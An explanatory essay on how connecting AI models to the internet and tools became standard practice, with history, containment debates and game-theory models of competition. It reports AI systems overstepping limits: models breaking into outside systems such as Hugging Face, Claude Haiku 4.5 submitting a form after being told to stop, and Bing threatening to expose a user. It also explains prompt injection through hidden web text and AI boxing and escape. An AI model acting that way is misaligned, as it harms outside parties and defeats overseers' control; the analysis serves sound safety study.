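# Connecting AI systems to the internet and tools: how it became standard practice among developers, and whether it can be reversed

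## What it means to connect an AI system to the internet and tools

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, takes in text (often images too) and produces text. Connecting one to the internet and tools means surrounding it with software that uses its output to fetch information for it and carry out actions, such as searching the web, running a program, sending an email or filling in a form. In 2021 developers mostly offered models without these connections. By 2026 web search was an ordinary feature, and developers were also selling agents, meaning AI models that work towards a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic removed live internet access from parts of their own training and testing after models had got into outside systems without permission. Whether developers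 could undo the wider practice depends a good deal on what "connected" and "undo" mean, and people use both words loosely.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the announcement of the chatbot's first add-ons, explains that a language model can learn only from its training data, and that the one thing it can do unaided is "emit text". That text may contain good instructions for booking a flight, but some other process has to follow them.

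### One request, step by step

That other process is ordinary software. A programmer describes each operation on offer (its name, what it does, what inputs it needs) and sends the descriptions to the model along with the user's question. Each operation is a tool, and a tool call is the model's structured request for one, which other software then carries out. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, works through a question about the weather in Paris:

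1. The application sends the model the question, plus a description of a weather tool that takes a location as its input.
2. The model doesn't answer yet. It writes a tool call: the tool's name, with "Paris" in the location slot.
3. The application reads the call and looks up the weather, by whatever method its programmer chose.
4. The application sends the model the whole exchange so far, with the result added: 25 degrees.
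5. The model writes its answer, or it writes another tool call and the cycle repeats.

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. It receives only a tool's description and results, not the code behind it. When a business gives Claude access to its customer database, the business's own application runs the code, as it does for tools that control a desktop or a browser. Anthropic's servers run web searches, and may run several for one question before the business sees any reply. So Anthropic can shut off some tools, and the business can shut off others.

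Connection is a property of the software around a model. If a developer removes the list of tools, the same model goes back to only generating text, with no retraining needed. Training does affect how well a model uses tools, though. Anthropic has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools for shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system), file editing and browser control, and Claude calls those tools more reliably as a result. Developers that want their products to use tools well therefore have a reason to supply tools during training too.

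How much each tool can do matters more than how many tools there are. A weather tool might accept only a place name, while a shell tool accepts any command the computer will run, which makes it much harder for the surrounding software to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

### Five levels of connection

Suppose Nadia asks an AI system to arrange dinner for six in Lyon on Sunday evening, with a decent vegetarian option.

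With **no connection**, the model answers from its training data. It can name restaurants that were good when the data ended and draft a booking message, but it can't check whether the restaurants are still open. This level is enough for many tasks, such as translation and summarising.

With **search of a stored web**, the developer saves and indexes copies of web pages, and the model searches those copies without visiting the restaurant's own website. OpenAI offers this to some organisations with strict rules on data, as its *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* explains. Nadia's model might now find a menu and opening hours, but they could be last season's, because OpenAI promises no refresh schedule for any particular page. A result may also not show when the copy was made. Pages that need a login or change constantly, such as the one listing Sunday's free tables, may be incomplete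 or missing.

**Reading live pages** avoids stale information because the software fetches the current page when the user asks, so the model sees the notice that the kitchen is shut until September. OpenAI restricted its 2023 browsing add-on to GET requests, the messages a browser sends to ask for a page, and ruled out submitting forms, so Nadia's model could read about the restaurant but couldn't book it. OpenAI noted that this restriction reduces some safety risks without eliminating them. One reason is that every live request leaves the developer's network, and the web address itself can carry information. If a model fetches an address that ends in Nadia's phone number, the site's owner receives the number. Reading stored pages doesn't leak information this way, which is the main security difference between the two kinds of reading.

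The next level is **acting through approved services**. A company publishes a description of the requests its system accepts, and once the user enables the service, the model can call it. The model can do only what the service has built in. OpenTable, the restaurant booking service, was among the first companies to build a ChatGPT plugin, alongside Expedia and Instacart. Nadia gets her table if the restaurant is on the service. Many services now connect through a shared format, the Model Context Protocol.

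**Open use** of a browser, code and the user's accounts removes that limit. A 2025 example is ChatGPT agent, which works on its own computer and can use a person's email and web apps, as described in VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. It merged two earlier OpenAI products, deep research and Operator. Deep research read widely and wrote long reports but couldn't interact with websites or get past a login, and Operator was weak at analysis. For Nadia, a system like this could check her calendar, find that the restaurant takes bookings only through a form on its own site, fill in the form, pay the deposit with her saved card and email the other five guests, without anyone having listed these actions in advance.

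The ladder is a simplification, because the tools a model has and the places those tools can reach vary separately. ChatGPT's 2023 code add-on ran Python programs without internet access. Since the autumn of 2026, models in OpenAI's training environment have had browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, but everything they browse comes from a stored web that OpenAI calls an "offline world". This setup combines the tools of open use with the reach of stored search.

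### What connection gives and what it exposes

Most of the benefits of connecting a model are still the ones OpenAI gave for plugins in 2023. A connected model can report facts newer than its training data and attach references so that a reader can check the answer. It can also finish a job it could otherwise only describe, such as booking a table for Nadia instead of just listing restaurants.

Connecting a model to outside systems also exposes those systems to the model's actions, including its mistakes. In one Anthropic case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

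The model reads text written by strangers, some of them hostile. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. Tool results return to the model as text, and in Anthropic's format they arrive inside a user message, the same type of message that carries the user's own requests. They are labeled as tool results, but a label can't stop a model from acting on what it reads. For example, a review of Nadia's restaurant could contain a line, in white type on a white background, telling the model to forward her recent emails to some address. At the stored-web level the worst outcome is probably a bad answer, but a model with open use of her accounts might send the emails.

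The software developer Willison (2026) describes a "lethal trifecta" behind this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that targets the third. It restricts browsing to saved pages and turns off agent mode and deep research. For personal accounts, it also blocks actions in connected apps that conflict with its protections. Instructions planted in a saved page or an uploaded file can still distort the answer.

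Developers also contain models with sandboxes and air gaps. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach. An air gap separates a system from outside networks, including the internet, either physically or through network configuration. Unlike an air-gapped system, a sandbox may have an internet connection, perhaps limited to a short list of permitted sites (an allowlist). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists sandboxes and network isolation as separate requirements. The company designed the network controls so that one compromised program would not by itself open a route to the internet.

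A system with "no internet access" may still not be air-gapped. After the July 2026 incident in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI cut outbound connections from its training environment, except some for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI's own testing agents then found vulnerabilities in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened the network. Full physical separation would cost far more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that it would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the expense, according to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

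### Three settings

Developers make decisions about connecting a model to the internet and tools during at least three stages of its life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, which fits other developers well enough.

A model in a product for users has finished its safety training, and the company has chosen to release it. The developer decides which connections exist, and customers choose among them. For instance, an office administrator may allow an app to read files but not change them. Users quickly notice when a connection is lost, because they rely on it for questions such as what the opening hours are on Sunday.

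Employees of AI developers use models internally, sometimes unreleased ones, for practical jobs such as writing code. OpenAI's staff can let these models reach the wider internet, the workplace chat service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November 2026 policy. Customers have no say in this internal use and mostly can't see it, but its consequences can reach beyond the company. Adler, in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, compared the risk to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight onto people who weren't passengers.

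During training and testing, the developer alone decides whether to connect a model, and the model is at its least predictable. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not yet have completed safety and alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as intended. Disconnecting a model also does less harm at this stage, since no customer is waiting for a current answer. According to Engadget, OpenAI says the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation". In 2026, OpenAI cut live access from the training of its most advanced models, and Anthropic restricted it across internal evaluations, but both companies went on selling models that search the live web.

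### Practice, norm, default and law

A common practice is something most members of a group do. Each may have a private reason, and any of them could stop without explaining. The practice is a norm if they also expect each other to follow it. A well-known norm on the web is to respect robots.txt, a file site owners can use to ask automated visitors to keep out of certain pages. Well-behaved software complies, although the file can't block anyone. OpenAI configured its 2023 browsing add-on to honour these files, and gave respect for the web's norms as a reason.

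A default is the setting that applies unless somebody changes it. It needs no shared expectation, and the people it affects may not know it exists. When a programmer gives an OpenAI model tools and specifies nothing further, the model determines when to call them and how many to call. The programmer can change this setting to force a call or forbid calls altogether. Connecting AI systems to the internet and tools became common without a legal requirement, meaning a rule that the state enforces with penalties.

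If connecting AI systems to the internet and tools is only a common practice, a developer can stop with little consequence. If it is a norm, customers and competitors treat the missing feature as a defect that needs explaining. One company can change a default, perhaps in an afternoon, but a norm shifts only once enough members of the group believe that the others are shifting too. Whether connection is a norm can also depend on the setting, since customers may expect live search in a chatbot but have no expectations about a training run.

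### What "reversed" could mean

The strictest meaning is a ban on any developer connecting a model, either at all or above a certain level. The level matters a lot. Nadia would keep live opening hours and a booking service if the ban covered only open use of people's accounts, but a ban on all live access would leave her with outdated information, such as last season's menu.

Reversal can also be partial, withdrawing connection from some models or in some settings while keeping it elsewhere. The OpenAI and Anthropic decisions of 2026 are partial reversals. Limits could also depend on what a model can do. For example, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems without expert help could stay offline while weaker models keep their tools.

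The mildest version keeps every connection available but off unless someone switches it on. ChatGPT mostly does the opposite. OpenAI described the restricted setting as unnecessary for most users in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, so live access stays on unless a user changes it. There are small exceptions, such as some regulated workspaces where search uses stored web pages by default. A default also restricts users less when it is easy to change. On a personal account, a user in Lockdown Mode can turn it off for a single chat from a menu beside the text box.

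## How the practice spread from one developer to the next, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI presents Lockdown Mode as a setting that most people don't need. Twenty years earlier, most people who wrote about advanced AI assumed its builders would seal it off, and they argued about whether that would work.

### The expectation of isolation

Sealing off a powerful AI is usually called boxing. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, describes this as isolating the AI so that it can interact with the world only through limited communication with a human. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show that the human was the weak point. In private text chats of at least two hours, he played the AI and a volunteer played a gatekeeper determined not to let it out. He offered the first gatekeeper $10 for holding firm and the second $20, and both let him out. The players kept the conversations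 secret, and Yudkowsky lost some later games. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is a fair description.

Under one of his rules, the AI player couldn't win just by obtaining something that "a real AI could obviously use to get loose". One of his examples was an internet connection limited to GET requests. In 2023, OpenAI put the same limit on ChatGPT's browser as a safety feature.

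By 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, boxing was one of several proposed controls. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) lists others from Bostrom, including tripwires that shut a system down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. A summary of Bostrom's book on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes the concern that an AI could send radio signals by moving electrons around inside its own processors, so its builders might need a metal enclosure to block them. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) expected "prudent" teams to test artificial general intelligence (a system roughly as capable as a person across most tasks) heavily before using it. They were concerned with how to build a container for running those tests safely, since such a system might tamper with the tests or copy itself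 onto the internet.

Apart from doubts about the gatekeeper, the main objection was that a box tight enough to work would make the AI worthless. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument. Computers buried under a dozen metres of concrete are safe but useless. If the AI may instead talk to one person, Alice, who builds the technology it describes, then she will be doing things she doesn't fully understand, and the AI will be acting on the world through her. The page calls the idea that companies might even try boxing "rather quaint".

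Both sides of this debate were mostly thinking about a superhuman system, and hardly anyone campaigned to box the much weaker models that companies were about to sell. In early 2023 some AI-safety commentators blamed their own community for this. They said it had decided that boxing would eventually fail, and so had never pressed companies to do it in the meantime, when it might have gained time or exposed problems early. Nobody can know whether pressure would have worked. The companies had strong reasons to resist it, and the one early project that did draw objections went ahead.

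### WebGPT, December 2021

That project was OpenAI's WebGPT, though it wasn't the first model to search the web. Facebook's BlenderBot 2.0 already searched the internet for current information on topics such as films, and Google's LaMDA checked facts against web sources, according to VentureBeat's *Language models that can search the web hold promise*.

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues went further by having the model do the browsing. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's text-only model, to use a simplified text browser. At each step, software gave the model a written summary of the question, the current page and what it had done so far. The model replied with one command, which could be to search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage, or stop and answer. The software ignored any other reply. When browsing ended, the model wrote an answer using the passages it had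 quoted.

WebGPT learned its browsing commands from around 6,000 human demonstrations. The researchers then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

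The stated reason was accuracy. OpenAI said that language models tend to "hallucinate" when a task needs obscure knowledge, and that people can check an answer more easily when it has sources. There was also a safety motive. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, a post on the thinking behind WebGPT, presents work on truthful models as practice for the harder job of controlling more powerful ones. Nakano and colleagues thank Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, both AI-safety researchers, for suggesting the project.

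The model was tightly restricted. It could send queries to Microsoft's Bing search service and follow existing links, but it couldn't fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues warned, for example, that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to manufacture a reliable-looking reference, and that if it stumbled on that trick during training, the training would probably reinforce it. They thought GPT-3 was far too weak to get around the limits, but wrote that as models became more capable, the burden of proving that web access was safe should rise, "even at train time".

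WebGPT had live internet access during training as well as afterwards, so the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book is wrong, at least in this case, to state that AIs don't get internet access while training. OpenAI connected a model to the internet during training before it connected one in any product.

Some safety researchers argued that rewarding a model for acting on the live internet was among the worst directions the field could take, and that the project would encourage others to copy it. Defenders replied that cutting off the web makes a model much less useful and only slightly safer, and that a weaker model with more tools is a better choice than a stronger, isolated one. They also thought it better to encounter bad behaviour early, while it could do little harm. Their case was strong for GPT-3 but is weaker as a general policy, because it depends on somebody noticing when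 the model is no longer weak, and then stopping.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without web access. MIT Technology Review (2022) reported the same day that John Schulman, one of WebGPT's lead researchers, thought OpenAI might add WebGPT's abilities within months. OpenAI was therefore considering web access before any rival had a connected chatbot on the market, which counts against the simplest explanation, that Microsoft forced OpenAI to add it.

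### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft still beat OpenAI to a commercial product. On 7 February 2023 it announced a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that read live search results, and presented it as a challenge to Google. It admitted users gradually from a waiting list. The chatbot soon became notorious for strange and hostile replies. The AI researcher davidad (2023) posted an exchange on Twitter in which the chatbot looked through a user's tweets about it, then threatened to expose the user's personal information and ruin their chances of getting a job.

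Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, at first to five exchanges per session. The limit did not affect the chatbot's web connection, even though that connection had let it find the tweets.

*Boxing might work but we wont use it*, a blog post from 15 February 2023, treated Bing as proof that the debate over isolating AI systems ("boxing") was over. Its author still thought boxing was technically promising, because designers could stack many independent defences and an AI would know little about them, but no longer believed anyone would use it. Bing was already online, developers were racing one another, and free software such as LangChain let anybody with a downloadable model and a few graphics processors connect it to tools. The post predicted that developers would deploy future systems to the internet immediately, "probably even during training", which was already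 partly true given WebGPT.

### The plugin launch, March 2023

OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins on 23 March, about six weeks after the new Bing. ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023) observed that the plugins put ChatGPT on par with Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The announcement included twelve outside partners, plus a web browser and a code tool that OpenAI hosted itself.

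OpenAI said it introduced plugins because users had been asking for them since ChatGPT's launch and many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. For the browser, it cited earlier work on WebGPT, BlenderBot 2.0, LaMDA and GopherCite, a question-answering model from Google's sister company DeepMind. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called plugins "very experimental still" but "a heavily requested feature", according to The Decoder. Outsiders also saw a business motive. VentureBeat's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a platform overnight with addition of plugins* quoted people who expected OpenAI to build a developer platform that could threaten Apple's App Store.

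OpenAI justified going ahead by releasing plugins gradually, an approach it calls iterative deployment. It argued that a company can't foresee in a laboratory everything people will do with a product, so it should let in a small group, watch, fix what goes wrong and then let in more. Testers inside and outside OpenAI had already found that plugins without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information sent to them. OpenAI used these findings to restrict risky behaviour and to argue for a slow rollout from a waiting list.

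OpenAI's code tool ran Python in a sandbox with a firewall and no internet access, so that code written by the model couldn't cause unintended effects outside. OpenAI admitted that this made the tool less useful and called it "the right initial tradeoff".

One of the twelve partners was Zapier, a service that links other companies' software together. The day after the launch, davidad noted that OpenAI had cut the code tool off from the internet for safety but had also partnered with Zapier so that ChatGPT could carry out over 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. The Decoder listed Gmail, Google Sheets and Trello among the apps Zapier could reach.

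OpenAI's announcement described third-party plugins as the "safety-first" way of connecting a model to the outside world. This was partly justified, since code can do nearly anything a computer can do, while a Zapier action is defined in advance and the user has to enable the plugin. But predefined actions can still cause harm. Sending an email is one such action, and fraudulent email was among the problems that OpenAI's own testers had found. A user who enabled Zapier together with a plugin that read outside web pages would also have assembled all three parts of what Willison later named the lethal trifecta, and a firewall around the code tool did nothing to prevent that.

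Another reply to davidad's post asked what plugins allowed that programmers couldn't already do. OpenAI sold access to its models through a programming interface, so anyone with some skill could already connect GPT-4 to an email account. But plugins made this easier and let people who couldn't code connect a model by ticking a box. OpenAI had also trained the model on when to call a plugin, which outside programmers could only approximate with instructions.

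Critics of gradual release doubted that temporary limits would last, and asked in particular how long the browser would remain read-only. They expected competitors to feel obliged to follow. They also thought mild early mishaps might teach the public that connected AI was merely annoying, when the purpose of learning early was to prepare for something worse.

The argument for gradual release has some merit, since real use exposes faults that testing misses. But OpenAI added users gradually while allowing an enormous range of actions from the first day. Its announcement also named no finding that would make it stop, so the staged release was mostly a plan for continuing.

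The outside plugins did badly. In June 2023 Willison (2023) wrote that Altman had reportedly conceded that they lacked product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them. Willison used ChatGPT's browsing and code tools every day but hadn't found an outside plugin worth keeping. A few clicks on the plugin maker's own website were often easier. OpenAI later retired plugins but kept browsing and code.

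### The summer without browsing

OpenAI released ChatGPT's browsing feature in June 2023 and quickly pulled it because it was bypassing paywalls and privacy settings, according to *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose* (Lazzaro, 2023). In late September, OpenAI restored it for paying customers and promised to extend it to everyone soon. This is the earliest case of a leading developer removing live internet access from a major product, and the removal lasted about three months.

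OpenAI was likely to bring browsing back because it had withdrawn the feature over how the browser treated other people's content, a fault it could repair without giving up browsing. Had it withdrawn browsing because models with web access were dangerous in themselves, it would have needed a new argument to restore it.

Users could also get browsing elsewhere. Lazzaro mentions third-party extensions and Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, so anyone who missed browsing in ChatGPT could open Bing and have essentially the same model read the live web. Google's chatbot Bard could read the web too. Meanwhile, ChatGPT was limited to training data that ended in September 2021 and was falling further out of date each month, and the withdrawal protected publishers only from OpenAI's own browser.

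OpenAI treated the browser's return as routine and announced it on social media without a blog post, though it had published pages of safety discussion when it released the browser six months earlier.

### From function calling to agents

In June 2023, while browsing was being switched on and off, OpenAI introduced function calling, the method from the Paris weather example. It let any programmer build on the idea behind plugins. OpenAI recommended, but did not require, that programmers use only trusted tools and ask the user to confirm before an action with real consequences, such as sending an email or buying something. OpenAI could choose its plugin partners, but with function calling, thousands of outside companies decided what to connect.

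Anthropic had been the conspicuous holdout. For two years its Claude app couldn't search the web, and it gained the feature only in March 2025, at first for paying users in the United States. The delay applied to Anthropic's own app and didn't reflect a general policy of keeping models offline. Anthropic had sold access to Claude through a programming interface since 2023, and other companies used that access to connect the model to the web. Perplexity, whose product answers questions from live web pages, offered Claude as one of its models well before Anthropic's own app could search.

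Anthropic was also the first large developer to offer something more powerful than search. In October 2024, five months before Claude's app got web search, it released a test version of computer use, in which the model looks at screenshots and sends back mouse movements and keystrokes. Anthropic warned that the feature was clumsy and error-prone and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Much like OpenAI in 2023, it argued that it was better to face the safety problems now, before more capable models made them more serious. But Anthropic trained its model differently, teaching it the skill on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and keeping it off the internet during this training for safety reasons.

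The browser agents that followed were also restricted. Google gave trusted testers Project Mariner in December 2024. It could act only in the browser tab the user had open, and it asked before making a purchase. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 to US subscribers on its most expensive plan, and merged it into ChatGPT agent that July. Operator handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. The 2023 browser could not submit a form, so in about two years the main safeguard had changed from preventing actions to asking permission for them. Permission is a weaker protection because it depends on the model recognising which actions are serious and on a person reading the question before clicking yes.

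By 2026, agents that searched, ran code and worked in users' accounts were ordinary products. Developers, including OpenAI, had also connected the models their own staff used. Customers had asked for web search in ChatGPT, but none had asked for this. The developers did it because they wanted to work faster.

### Who moved first

The table covers the large developers. Smaller companies were sometimes earlier (Perplexity had a live-web answer service in December 2022). The second row covers only commercial chatbots, so it leaves out BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that searched the internet, which Meta, Facebook's parent company, opened to the US public in August 2022 as a research demonstration. The dates mark the first release to anyone outside the company, including testers, except in the top row, where they mark publication. Delays are counted from calendar month to calendar month.

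| Capability | First mover | Months until others followed |
|---|---|---|
| Web search in a research model | Facebook, July 2021 | OpenAI 5, Google 6 |
| Live web search in a commercial chatbot | Microsoft, February 2023 | OpenAI 1, Google 1, Anthropic 25 |
| Running code in a chatbot | OpenAI, March 2023 | Google 3, Anthropic 19 |
| Function calling for programmers | OpenAI, June 2023 | Google 6, Anthropic 10 |
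| Control of a browser or whole computer | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google 2, OpenAI 3 |

No company led throughout, so the absence of any one pioneer would probably have delayed the practice but not prevented it. Short gaps between launches are also poor evidence of copying. Nobody builds a browser agent from nothing in two months, so Google must have been working on Mariner before Anthropic released computer use. But a rival's launch can quickly change a company's decision about releasing something it has already built. Google is the clearest example. It had a model that consulted the web by early 2022 but opened Bard to the public only after Microsoft's launch.

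### A norm, or imitation for profit?

This sequence of a few pioneers followed by a rush resembles the way norms spread among governments. In the standard account, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink draw on cases such as votes for women and the laws of war. Advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade some governments that a practice is right. The process reaches a tipping point once enough states have adopted the practice, often around a third of them, including the ones that matter most to the issue. Adoption then speeds up because other governments want to look legitimate and be well thought of by their peers. Eventually people take the practice for granted and stop discussing it.

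The timing fits reasonably well. WebGPT had something like advocates, who believed that a model able to cite its sources would be more honest, and some of them wanted that for safety reasons. February and March 2023 look like a tipping point, since Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all released connected chatbots within about six weeks. With so few companies, though, "a third of the group" means one or two, so the threshold doesn't tell us much. People also quickly came to take the practice for granted. Two small signs of this are that ChatGPT's browsing returned without a blog post, and that the companion site to a book by two prominent advocates of caution describes isolation as quaint.

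The developers' motives fit Finnemore and Sikkink's account much less well. In that account, late adopters join because they care what other members of the group think of them. There is no evidence in the record that Google or OpenAI connected their chatbots to win the respect of other AI developers. OpenAI cited users' requests, and observers cited Bing and the prospect of a platform business. The companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book attributes the practice to money and rivalry: an assistant that can read a user's email earns more, and a company that holds back leaves the market to a more reckless one. Because each company's gain from connecting depends on what its rivals do, companies can rush to connect even if nobody thinks the practice is proper.

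OpenAI's handling of outside plugins suggests that demand, rather than reputation, was driving adoption. The company dropped the plugins after they failed to attract enough use, and kept the tools people used every day. If reputation had been the motive, OpenAI would have had a reason to keep the plugins for show, as governments sometimes keep commitments they don't much value.

The older norms of publishers and website owners mostly limited how developers connected their models to the internet, and had little effect on whether they did. OpenAI's browser obeyed robots.txt, and the company suspended browsing for a summer because the feature was getting past paywalls and privacy settings.

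Developers never settled on a common practice for internet access during training, so the norm account has least to explain there. OpenAI trained WebGPT on the live web in 2021. In 2024, Anthropic trained its computer-use model offline, then sold it for use on the open internet. Customers couldn't see how either model was trained and had no reason to expect one approach over the other.

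## Why competition pushes each developer to connect its models

A developer that connects its model for profit also takes on the risk of an incident, and its profit depends partly on what its rivals do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, gives a fairly simple way to see where that leads. The example below uses invented numbers to show how two companies can each make a sensible decision and both end up worse off.

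### Two developers, one decision

Suppose two developers, Ash and Birch, sell similar chatbots, and each has to decide whether to connect its model or keep it isolated. If neither connects, each earns $5 billion a year. If only one connects, customers switch to it, so it earns $8 billion and the other earns $2 billion. If both connect, the market grows and each earns $7 billion.

Two costs reduce these earnings. A developer that connects loses *c*, the expected cost of its own incidents (the chance of an incident times what it would cost the company). Each developer also loses 2 if its rival connects. This is a spillover cost, meaning harm from one developer's choice that falls on rivals or third parties. For example, a scandal at Birch might frighten off Ash's customers too.

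The table gives what Ash has left in each case. Birch's position is the same with the names swapped.

| | Birch isolates | Birch connects |
|---|---|---|
| Ash isolates | 5 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Ash connects | 8 − *c* | 7 − 2 − *c* = 5 − *c* |

If Birch isolates, Ash does better by connecting when 8 − *c* is more than 5, so *c* must be below 3. If Birch connects, Ash does better by connecting when 5 − *c* is more than 0, so *c* must be below 5.

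So when *c* is below 3, Ash connects no matter what Birch does, and Birch reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each ends up with 5 − *c* (4 when *c* = 1), although each would have had 5 if both had stayed isolated.

When *c* is between 3 and 5, it is stable for both companies to be isolated and also for both to be connected. At *c* = 4, if both are isolated, Ash would drop from 5 to 4 by connecting alone, so it stays isolated. If both are connected, Ash would drop from 1 to 0 by isolating alone, so it stays connected, even though both companies would much prefer to be isolated. Ash's best move therefore depends on what it expects Birch to do. At *c* = 4, it should connect if it thinks Birch is more likely than not to connect. At *c* = 3.5, a chance of just over one in four is enough.

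Above 5, both isolate. Even a developer that faces a connected rival loses less by staying out.

The spillover cost doesn't affect either threshold, because Ash loses that 2 whenever Birch connects, whatever Ash does. It does affect whether the two companies regret the result. Without it, each would get 7 − *c* if both connected, which is better than 5 whenever *c* is below 2. Much of the disagreement about whether competition has led developers into a trap is therefore about the size of this cost, which the developer that causes it doesn't bear and nobody measures well.

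### What the game leaves out

Developers have to guess *c*, which the game treats as known and fixed, and a company that hasn't yet had a serious incident will probably guess low. Suppose Ash and Birch both connect when *c* looks like 1, and then a run of incidents shows that it is really 4. Neither would have connected first had it known this, but now that both are connected, neither gains by disconnecting alone. A value of *c* high enough to have prevented the practice may therefore be too low to end it.

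Ash and Birch also choose only once, while real companies choose again with every release. Suppose both start isolated, and each will connect permanently if the other ever does. At *c* = 1, Ash could connect and make 7 this year instead of 5, but it would make only 4 in every later year. It will stay isolated if it values each year at least two-thirds as much as the one before. At *c* = 2, Ash would gain less this year by connecting and lose more in each later year, so one-third is enough.

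Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists what this kind of restraint needs: patient players, a game with no final round, and moves that everyone can see. Dasdan argues that AI development does not meet these conditions. That seems too sweeping for connection, because some kinds of connection are easier for rivals to see than others. Birch would notice within a day if Ash's chatbot began searching the web, but might never learn that Ash had connected a model during training. In every setting, though, companies will have little patience if they believe that the next year or two will decide who wins.

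Dasdan also sets out five conditions that together make a coordination failure hard to escape: there are several independent actors; each has a yes-or-no choice that can harm the others; the harmful option is better for each actor whatever the others do; everyone would prefer that nobody took it; and an agreement would be hard to enforce. Dasdan concludes that AI development meets all five and is harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons were. But Ash and Birch meet the third condition only while *c* is below 3. Between 3 and 5, each would isolate if it trusted the other to do the same, which is a much easier problem because reassurance might be enough to solve it. Anyone who calls the race to connect a hopeless dilemma is assuming, usually without saying so, that incidents do little harm to the company that causes them.

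Adding developers makes things worse in most versions. A company that holds back does less good when ten others are connecting their models, and it loses customers to all of them.

The yes-or-no choice is another simplification, because a developer could offer search of stored pages and keep many of its customers without letting a model act on live sites. The earnings also leave out users, who gain from connected models, perhaps by more than the companies lose, and outsiders, who can be hurt. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in whether OpenAI connected its models.

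### Racing to the Precipice

Ash and Birch differ only in whether they connect. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors give up when some are more capable than others. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The model randomly assigns each team a capability between 0 and a maximum called μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

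A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, is the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. When μ is large, differences in skill mostly settle the race and cutting corners gains little, but when μ is small, cutting corners can decide it.

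Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, where no team wants to change its safety level. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, so all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e* to it. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), with a maximum of 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, unless it was at the maximum.

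If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take big risks to catch up and strong teams stay careful. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and it gives up just enough safety to stop the runner-up from overtaking. Its safety level is the capability gap between the two divided by *e*, again with a ceiling of 1, so the danger is greater when the race is close.

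Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

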